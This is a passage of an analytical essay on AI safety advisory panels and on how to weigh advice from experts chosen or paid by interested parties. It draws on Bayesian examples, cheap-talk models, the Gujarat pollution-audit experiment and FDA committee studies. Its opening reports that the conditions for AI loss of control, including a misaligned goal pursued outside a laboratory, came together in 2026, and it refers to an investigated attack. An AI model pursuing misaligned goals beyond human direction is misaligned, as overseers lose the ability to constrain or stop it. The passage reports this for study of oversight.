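The UN panel mostly added interpretation. It defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio said researchers had long expected this to require three conditions: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific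 Panel on AI announced that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", but added that its brief did not predict a severe loss of control. The brief gave no probability or date for one. It reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity without recommending any.

In April, the scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety had been much bolder than the UN panel. Their London statement gave a date for its forecast about cyberattacks and asked for a legal compact. Bengio helps convene those dialogues and co-chairs the UN panel, so the difference probably comes more from the two groups' mandates than from disagreement about the evidence. The UN panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, and its forty members include people who would never have signed the London statement. A politician could still cite the UN panel's lack of a forecast as if it contradicted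 the scientists' forecast.

Members of the UN panel emphasised different things on the day the brief appeared. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that, at an event in New York, Barral said "investing in fear is not that helpful" and Ressa complained that debate swung between killer robots and indifference. Bengio asked people to separate what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate. These remarks don't contradict the brief, but a newspaper could have written two very different stories about the panel's work that day.

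### Competition for experts and for access to models

The UN had 65 applicants for each seat, so there is no general shortage of people willing to advise on AI. Far fewer have studied unreleased models or are well enough known to bring a panel publicity. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, chairs the International AI Safety Report and convenes the private dialogues. Nothing suggests that these bodies competed for him, and his presence may stop them from needlessly contradicting one another. But three reports led by the same person provide less independent support for a claim than three led by people with no ties to one another. He also has to divide his time among the three bodies.

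When Guterres endorsed the September brief, he invited experts from frontier AI laboratories and safety institutes to engage further with the panel's work, according to dpa-AFX. This added to the demand for these experts, whom private evaluators and government institutes also need. Those still employed by a company may need its permission to say much.

Access to models is scarcer because a developer has only a few employees who can explain an unreleased system, and time they spend with one evaluator is unavailable to others. The developer may also prefer evaluators who accept broad redactions to government testers who might talk to a regulator. Anthropic has given its fullest access to METR, a private group, while the UN panel has no right to examine any company's models. Neither fact shows that METR displaced an official tester. In this case, METR's access gave the UN panel evidence that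 the panel could not have collected itself.

The clearest threat to official access came from another government. The United States blocked British pre-release testing of AI models and lifted the block in October 2026. The British institute's technical skill could not make up for the lack of Washington's permission. Washington had used similar power in June. Tucker and colleagues recount that a Commerce Department export directive compelled Anthropic to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. The suspension lasted 18 days, and both it and its reversal depended on executive discretion.

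Now that the block has been lifted, British testers can seek access again, but they still need developers to agree, and an American government could block them again. Private evaluators based in the United States are no safer from such a block, so an outside panel in a third country would be a better backup for an official tester, if it could get access at all. A British law requiring developers to give the institute access might help with companies that sell their models in Britain, but those companies would face conflicting laws if the United States forbade them to comply.

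### When politicians can choose their advisers

The more panels there are, the easier it is for a politician to find one whose advice suits them. On the day the UN panel published its preliminary report, news broke of another UN-backed body, the AI for Good Global Commission. The ITU, which helps staff the UN panel's secretariat, was convening it. The commission's co-chairs were Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, and Paul Kagame, the President of Rwanda. Its members included the chief executives of Amazon and Nvidia, the president of Microsoft and an Anthropic co-founder, according to Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission*.

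Benioff said the commission's first meeting would discuss infrastructure, health, education, food security, disaster response, and trust and safety. Companies have useful knowledge about most of these, and a commission that wants data centres built has good reason to talk to Nvidia. But a government that found the scientific panel's warnings inconvenient could take part in the commission instead and still say it was working with the UN on AI. The risk would be smaller if the commission left assessments of danger to the panel.

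The United States went further and voted against appointing the UN panel's members. A government that rejects a panel before it has published anything is unlikely to change its mind after reading a report. The White House Accord may give companies a similar choice, since they can satisfy it with assessors they find comfortable.

California offers a more encouraging example, a panel that was partly official and partly independent. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, and announced that a panel of outside experts would help the state develop better rules. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. They kept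 their jobs outside the state government, but the governor had chosen them and set their subject.

In June 2025 the group recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents, and it made a case for outside assessment of risks. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and had co-founded an AI company, so a sceptic had good reason to expect the report to excuse the veto. Because the advice came partly from her, the group's support for new duties was more informative than the same advice from the bill's supporters would have been.

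Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, which contains versions of the first three ideas but does not require independent audits. The group's influence is more plausible than the Citizens' Advisory Council's influence on Reagan, because the governor had asked for advice, the experts published it and the legislature was revising a bill on the same subject. The experts did not put the issue on the agenda, since the bill's author had been trying to regulate frontier AI before the group existed, but they probably made a moderate bill easier for Newsom to sign.

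### What a second panel can add

A second panel is most useful for catching errors when it has evidence that the first one lacked. If the UN panel had obtained Hugging Face's logs separately, for instance, it could have tested METR's account of the attack against them. When two panels use the same transcripts, they can still check each other's reasoning, but neither can detect a missing file. Each should therefore state which evidence it shares with the other. The EU panel could in principle bring in new evidence, because an alert from its members might lead the Commission to demand documents that no private investigator had seen.

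Private groups are often faster than official panels, though by less than one might expect. METR and Redwood's researchers published four weeks after OpenAI agreed to the investigation. The UN panel was able to produce its brief less than four weeks later, partly because others had done the investigating and it released the text as an "advance unedited version". An official panel can also reach governments that do not follow AI research. The preliminary report went to all 193 UN member states, and Guterres issued a statement supporting the September brief on the day it appeared.

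However, attention from governments doesn't prove influence. Also on 21 September, 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, adopted a declaration that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control". They called for work towards an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. The declaration is closely in line with the brief, but diplomats must have drafted most of it before the brief came out. Unless the diplomats had seen a draft of the brief, it is more likely that both groups were reacting to the same incidents that summer.

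Having several panels also provides a backup when a government weakens one of them. Ministers can cut an institute's budget, change its purpose or keep its advice secret. Independent SAGE regularly briefed the British public on the pandemic while much of the official advice was still hard to see. It could do this because the figures it needed were mostly public. A private group replacing a silenced AI institute would need models to test and staff able to test them, and it would have to arrange both before the institute was silenced. The American evaluators already inside Anthropic and OpenAI come closest to being such a backup, but either company can decline to renew their access.

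## What models and experiments show about advisers chosen or paid by those they advise

Listeners usually discount advice from experts chosen or paid by an interested party. A calculation shows that the right discount depends partly on whether the experts are warning or reassuring. Economists have also modelled how experts talk when they and the listener want different decisions. Studies of pollution auditors in India and drug advisers in the United States provide evidence on how money and appointment affect experts' findings.

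### What a warning or a silence is worth

Suppose an official must judge a new AI system, and one in ten systems of its kind is unsafe. Before hearing any advice, the official should put the chance that this one is unsafe at 10 per cent. A panel then examines the system and either warns or stays silent. Three invented panels make different mistakes:

- The neutral panel warns about 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of safe ones.
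- The company-friendly panel warns only when the evidence is overwhelming, so it warns about 30 per cent of unsafe systems and 1 per cent of safe ones.
- The alarm-prone panel warns about 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 50 per cent of safe ones.

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to follow by counting 1,000 systems, of which 100 are unsafe and 900 are safe. For the neutral panel:

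1. It warns about 90 of the 100 unsafe systems and 90 of the 900 safe ones, which makes 180 warnings.
2. Half of those warnings are right, so a warning raises the probability from 10 to 50 per cent.
3. It stays silent about the other 820 systems, of which 10 are unsafe. Silence therefore cuts the probability to about 1 per cent.

The same steps give the figures for the other two panels.

| Panel | Warnings per 1,000 systems | Correct warnings | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after silence |
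|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 180 | 90 | 50% | 1% |
| Company-friendly | 39 | 30 | 77% | 7% |
| Alarm-prone | 540 | 90 | 17% | 2% |

A warning from the company-friendly panel is stronger evidence than one from the neutral panel, so the reported objections of OpenAI's well-being council deserved some weight. The friendly panel's silence offers little reassurance, though it is what the company would most like to quote. The alarm-prone panel's warning raises the official's estimate only from 10 to 17 per cent. Low grades in the AI Safety Index are fairly weak evidence for the same reason.

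The official also has to know which kind of panel is giving the advice. An official who mistakes the company-friendly panel for a neutral one will infer from its silence that the risk is 1 per cent when it is actually 7 per cent. Knowing who chose the members is therefore useful even if nobody can replace them.

### Why a decision-maker might want a biased panel

Advice is useful only if it could change a decision. An official who thinks delay is very harmful might hold back a release only if the chance of danger exceeds 60 per cent. The company-friendly panel can influence this official because its warning raises the probability to 77 per cent, while a neutral panel's warning leaves it at 50 per cent, too low to change the decision.

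By contrast, a very cautious official, who delays any release with more than a 5 per cent chance of danger, gains nothing from the company-friendly panel, because the official will delay whether it warns or not. The alarm-prone panel is useful because its silence would persuade the official to allow the release. With these numbers, the neutral panel would be more useful still, because it clears 820 systems instead of 460, and each panel misses 10 unsafe ones.

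In the *Journal of Politics* in 1985, the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that under certain reasonable conditions a rational decision-maker should practise "selective exposure", which here means seeking advice from people who lean the same way. He did not have to assume that such advice is cheaper or has any value in itself. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy. She argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a policy's harmful consequences when a neutral adviser's could not.

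Calvert's argument works only if the adviser might recommend something unexpected. A panel whose members would never warn about anything gives the official no information. The argument is also easy to abuse, because a minister can consult friends, hear no objection and take their silence as approval. By Calvert's logic, Team B's verdict should hardly have moved the board that sponsored it.

### When a second panel agrees

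After one warning from the neutral panel, the official thinks the system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. A second neutral panel then examines the same system. Its errors are independent of the first panel's, meaning a mistake by one panel does not make the same mistake by the other more likely.

This second panel is nine times as likely to warn if the system is unsafe (90 per cent) as if it is safe (10 per cent). If it warns, the odds of danger rise from even to 9 to 1, a probability of 90 per cent. If it stays silent, the odds fall to 1 to 9, which returns the official to the original 10 per cent.

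A second panel that only copies the first adds no evidence, because it would have repeated the warning whether or not it was right. The probability stays at 50 per cent however many copies the official collects.

Most real panels fall between these cases. Suppose the second panel repeats the first half of the time and judges for itself the other half. Once the first panel has warned, the second will warn in 95 per cent of cases if the system is unsafe and in 55 per cent if it is safe. Its agreement raises the probability that the system is unsafe only from 50 to about 63 per cent. The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face attack repeated counts from METR, so it gave no independent support for them.

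### When the expert wants a different decision

The three invented panels have fixed habits, but real experts can choose their words to influence what the listener does. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed expert advising someone whose interests partly differ from the expert's. In the model, the expert in effect divides the range of possible facts into blocks and reveals only which block contains the truth.

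Economists usually teach the model with a simple example. The risk from a system is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the expert knows the number. The official chooses how strict to make the rules and loses the square of the gap between strictness and risk. The expert wants strictness to exceed the risk by a fixed amount *b*, the bias, and loses the square of the gap between strictness and that higher target. Both know the bias. Talking itself adds nothing to the expert's loss, and the official cannot check what the expert says.

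Under these conditions, the expert won't report exact numbers honestly. An expert with a bias of 0.1 who saw a risk of 0.5 would report 0.6 if the official believed every number. The official would learn to subtract 0.1, the expert would then report 0.7, and the numbers would soon carry no information. The expert can still report rough categories honestly, because a false category would move the rules further than the expert wants.

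With a bias of 0.1, the expert can use two messages, "low" and "high". The boundary between them follows from four steps:

1. Call the boundary *c*. On hearing "low", the official knows only that the risk is between 0 and *c*, and chooses the midpoint, *c*/2. On hearing "high", the official chooses (1 + *c*)/2.
2. An expert who sees a risk of exactly *c* must find the two messages equally good. Otherwise experts near the boundary would switch messages, and the boundary would move.
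3. That expert wants strictness of *c* + 0.1, which must therefore lie halfway between the official's two choices: *c* + 0.1 = (1 + 2*c*)/4.
4. The solution is *c* = 0.3. The official chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high", and the expert at the boundary wants 0.4, which is 0.25 from each.

A third message is impossible. By similar algebra, each category must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, which is 0.4 here. Even if the lowest category had almost no width, the three together would need a width of 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the scale is only 1 long.

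The more biased the adviser, the less information the advice can convey. The last column gives the official's average squared error as a share of what it would be with no advice.

| Bias | Most messages possible | Boundaries | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 100% |

Once the expert's bias reaches 0.25, the expert conveys nothing, however much they know. These results are best cases, because lecture notes from Columbia University state a theorem that any smaller number of categories is also possible, including a single one, which conveys nothing. An official who expects only noise will ignore the expert, who then has no reason to say anything meaningful.

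When the expert wants stricter rules, "low" covers a narrower range than "high" and so gives the official more information. If the expert instead wants looser rules, the boundary moves to 0.7 and "high" becomes the more precise message. The three invented panels similarly showed that advice against an expert's known leaning is more informative.

The expert gains nothing from the bias, because the official allows for it and sets rules that are no stricter on average than they would be under full honesty. But the rules fit the risk less well, which harms both of them. An expert who could prove a claim would do better than one who can only assert it, so both have an interest in anything that lets the official check the expert's claims. The model only partly applies to a panel that publishes its data and methods.

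### Consulting two interested experts

*A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) extends the model to two experts who speak one after the other. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but it always helps if their biases are opposed. When they are opposed, an extended debate with rebuttals can bring out the whole truth.

The result for like-minded experts differs from the earlier calculation, in which a second warning raised the probability from 50 to 90 per cent, because the two make different assumptions about the experts. In Krishna and Morgan's model both experts see the facts perfectly, so the second can help only by keeping the first honest, and someone with the same leaning has little reason to do that. The neutral panels in the earlier calculation were honest but fallible, so the second could catch the first one's mistakes. An official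 who doubts only the experts' knowledge should therefore look for independent work, while one who doubts only their motives should look for an expert with the opposite leaning.

More advice is not always better. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an ally who knows less, a better-informed adviser with a stronger bias, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may do best to stop consulting the ally, because that keeps the informed adviser truthful. One way to understand this is that a sole adviser has to be careful, since exaggerating might push the decision too far, while exaggerating is safer when the leader also hears from others. If the bias grows further, the leader should drop the informed adviser and go back to the ally.

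Governments face roughly this choice when they decide how much to consult AI developers. But the models assume that the official knows the direction and size of each expert's bias. An official can guess that a company's employee wants looser rules, but the bias of a professor with several grants and a public reputation is much harder to judge.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

We cannot tell from theory how large such biases are in practice. The best experiment on experts hired by those they assess took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The factories chose and paid the auditors, who measured air and water pollution in three visits a year. Auditors could lose their licence for false reports, but hardly anyone checked the reports.

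Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) estimated in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

With the state's pollution regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, four things changed:

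- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without notice, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year the fee depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

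Late in the second year, the researchers also ordered backchecks at some plants under the old system to compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution. Auditors there had reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for boiler dust, but the backchecks found 59 per cent above it. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just under the limit.

| | Plant hires the auditor | Auditor assigned and paid centrally |
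|---|---|---|
| Audited dust readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backchecked dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as legal | About 29% | About 5% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants that had not hired them than at plants that had, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. This weakens the argument that a company's panel can be trusted because its members have integrity, although a professor with a secure job depends much less on the company than these auditors did on their clients.

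Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). This estimate is less certain than the one for false reports because it partly reflects a few very dirty plants under the old system. It drops to 0.11 if the researchers cap the highest 1 per cent of readings, though they give good reasons to think those readings are genuine. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator punished them hardest. Plants at more than ten times a limit received a closure warning or had their utilities cut off in over 70 per cent of cases, compared with less than 10 per cent for plants slightly over the limit.

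Because the experiment tested the changes as a package, it cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that this change had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised it separately. They argue that the changes depended on one another. Without backchecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still write a false report. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have brought in work.

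In the Gujarat experiment, clients neither paid nor chose their auditors, so it does not show that ending client payment alone is enough. This matters for METR, which works unpaid inside companies that still choose their evaluators.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They warned that the gains might shrink over time, for instance if the backcheckers began to collude with the auditors.

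### Drug advisers with ties to companies

Expert committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new medicines resemble AI panels more than pollution auditors do. Their members weigh incomplete evidence and vote, and the agency can ignore their advice. Many members also have financial ties to the company whose drug is under review (the sponsor) or to its competitors.

In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She reported her results as odds ratios, which compare the odds that a member with financial ties votes for the sponsor with the odds for a member without ties. The last column converts these ratios into percentages, assuming that a member without ties is equally likely to vote either way.

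| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of a vote for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (may be chance) | 54% |
| To the sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Kanter, has estimated the overall effect of a tie to the sponsor at about 10 percentage points, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*. Two earlier studies had found no significant link. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016), a summary by the Milbank Quarterly, which published her work, attributes the difference to her much larger set of votes.

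The figure for advisory boards is the most relevant to AI, because OpenAI and Axon both recruited experts to such boards. Serving on a board may not have changed anyone's opinion, since a drug company may invite doctors who already like its product. A listener should discount the vote either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. Banning fees would do little if the company was choosing people for their existing views.

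An evaluator who works with several AI developers is probably less biased than one who depends on a single company when the question is about one developer. But AI developers share an interest in light regulation, so ties to several of them may not cancel out on that subject. Drug advisory panels are different, because a drug's competitors lose when its sponsor wins approval, and a panel member with ties to both has reasons to vote either way.

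Other evidence is more mixed. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Riskind, 2019) found only a weak link between ties and votes for approval under the FDA's own narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. The paper also examined a law that in effect excluded members with conflicts, which had the unintended results of sharply lowering the committees' average expertise and increasing votes for approval.

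Biased votes may not change a committee's verdict. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, covers 221 FDA advisory committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73 per cent of them, at least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict. Excluding everyone with a conflict would usually have made the margin less favourable to the drug but would not have reversed any result. The consumer group Public Citizen, which hosts the article on its website, had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure and might have preferred a more damaging finding.

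Members with conflicts of interest can change the outcome of a close vote. The same article describes a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, where 93 per cent of the votes from people who had consulted for the makers favoured the drugs, compared with 56 per cent of the votes from people without conflicts. Without the consultants, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three. According to Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial*, the outcome of one of six votes on cancer drugs would have changed if members with conflict-of-interest waivers had not taken part.

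A listener can adjust only for ties that are public. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reviewed 17 FDA meetings on opioids held between 2018 and 2025. It counted 15 occasions when a member had to stay out because of a conflict of interest or the appearance of one, and one waiver for a financial conflict. The report criticised the FDA for still not publishing how it makes these decisions, more than 13 years after a law required it to issue guidance.

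Advisers can also have financial ties through an organisation. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) examined the members who represent patients and the public. At 38 per cent of 234 meetings, at least one of them was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies, and at 11 per cent the group took money from the sponsor. They did not test whether these ties affected votes. Many members of AI panels lead or work for non-profits that depend on grants, so a form that asks only about personal income would miss a lot of such ties.

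Conflicts of interest can become rarer when an agency attends to them. The share of members of the FDA's vaccine committee who reported one was 11.1 per cent in 2000 and has been under 4 per cent since 2010, according to CIDRAP's *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers*.

### What an AI panel's report can be checked against

Gujarat's auditors measured substances that anyone with the right equipment could measure again. The legal limit for dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the engineering colleges used the same methods as the auditors. AI safety often has no such agreed measurement. If one panel reports that a developer could lose control of a model and another disagrees, no instrument can show which is right. Both panels may be honest and may have tested the model differently.

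Without such a measurement, nobody can pay evaluators for accuracy or work out how often a panel warns about safe systems. The 90 and 10 per cent in the opening example are invented, and the real figures for a panel are very hard to estimate. Warnings also prevent some of the evidence from emerging, because if a company withholds a model after a panel objects, outsiders may never learn whether the model would have done harm.

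These panels have also issued so few verdicts that even a large bias could go undetected. Pham-Kanter needed thousands of votes to detect a bias of about 10 percentage points. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have issued five statements, and DeepMind Health's reviewers wrote two reports.

A second team could backcheck some parts of an AI assessment, as was done in Gujarat, by rerunning a random fifth of an evaluator's tests or confirming that a developer ran a test it claims to have run. METR and Redwood's researchers did something similar at OpenAI when they used a random sample to check the transcripts. Such checks would expose false results, but they would not show whether the evaluator had chosen the right tests.

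Random assignment would also be harder to arrange. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions, while only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model. A developer could guess which of them it would get, and each organisation would know that the developer might later offer it other work. The regulator in Gujarat could disconnect a factory's electricity, and truthful audits led to cleaner water mainly at the plants that had reason to fear this. The White House Accord gives nobody a comparable power over an AI developer that receives a bad report.
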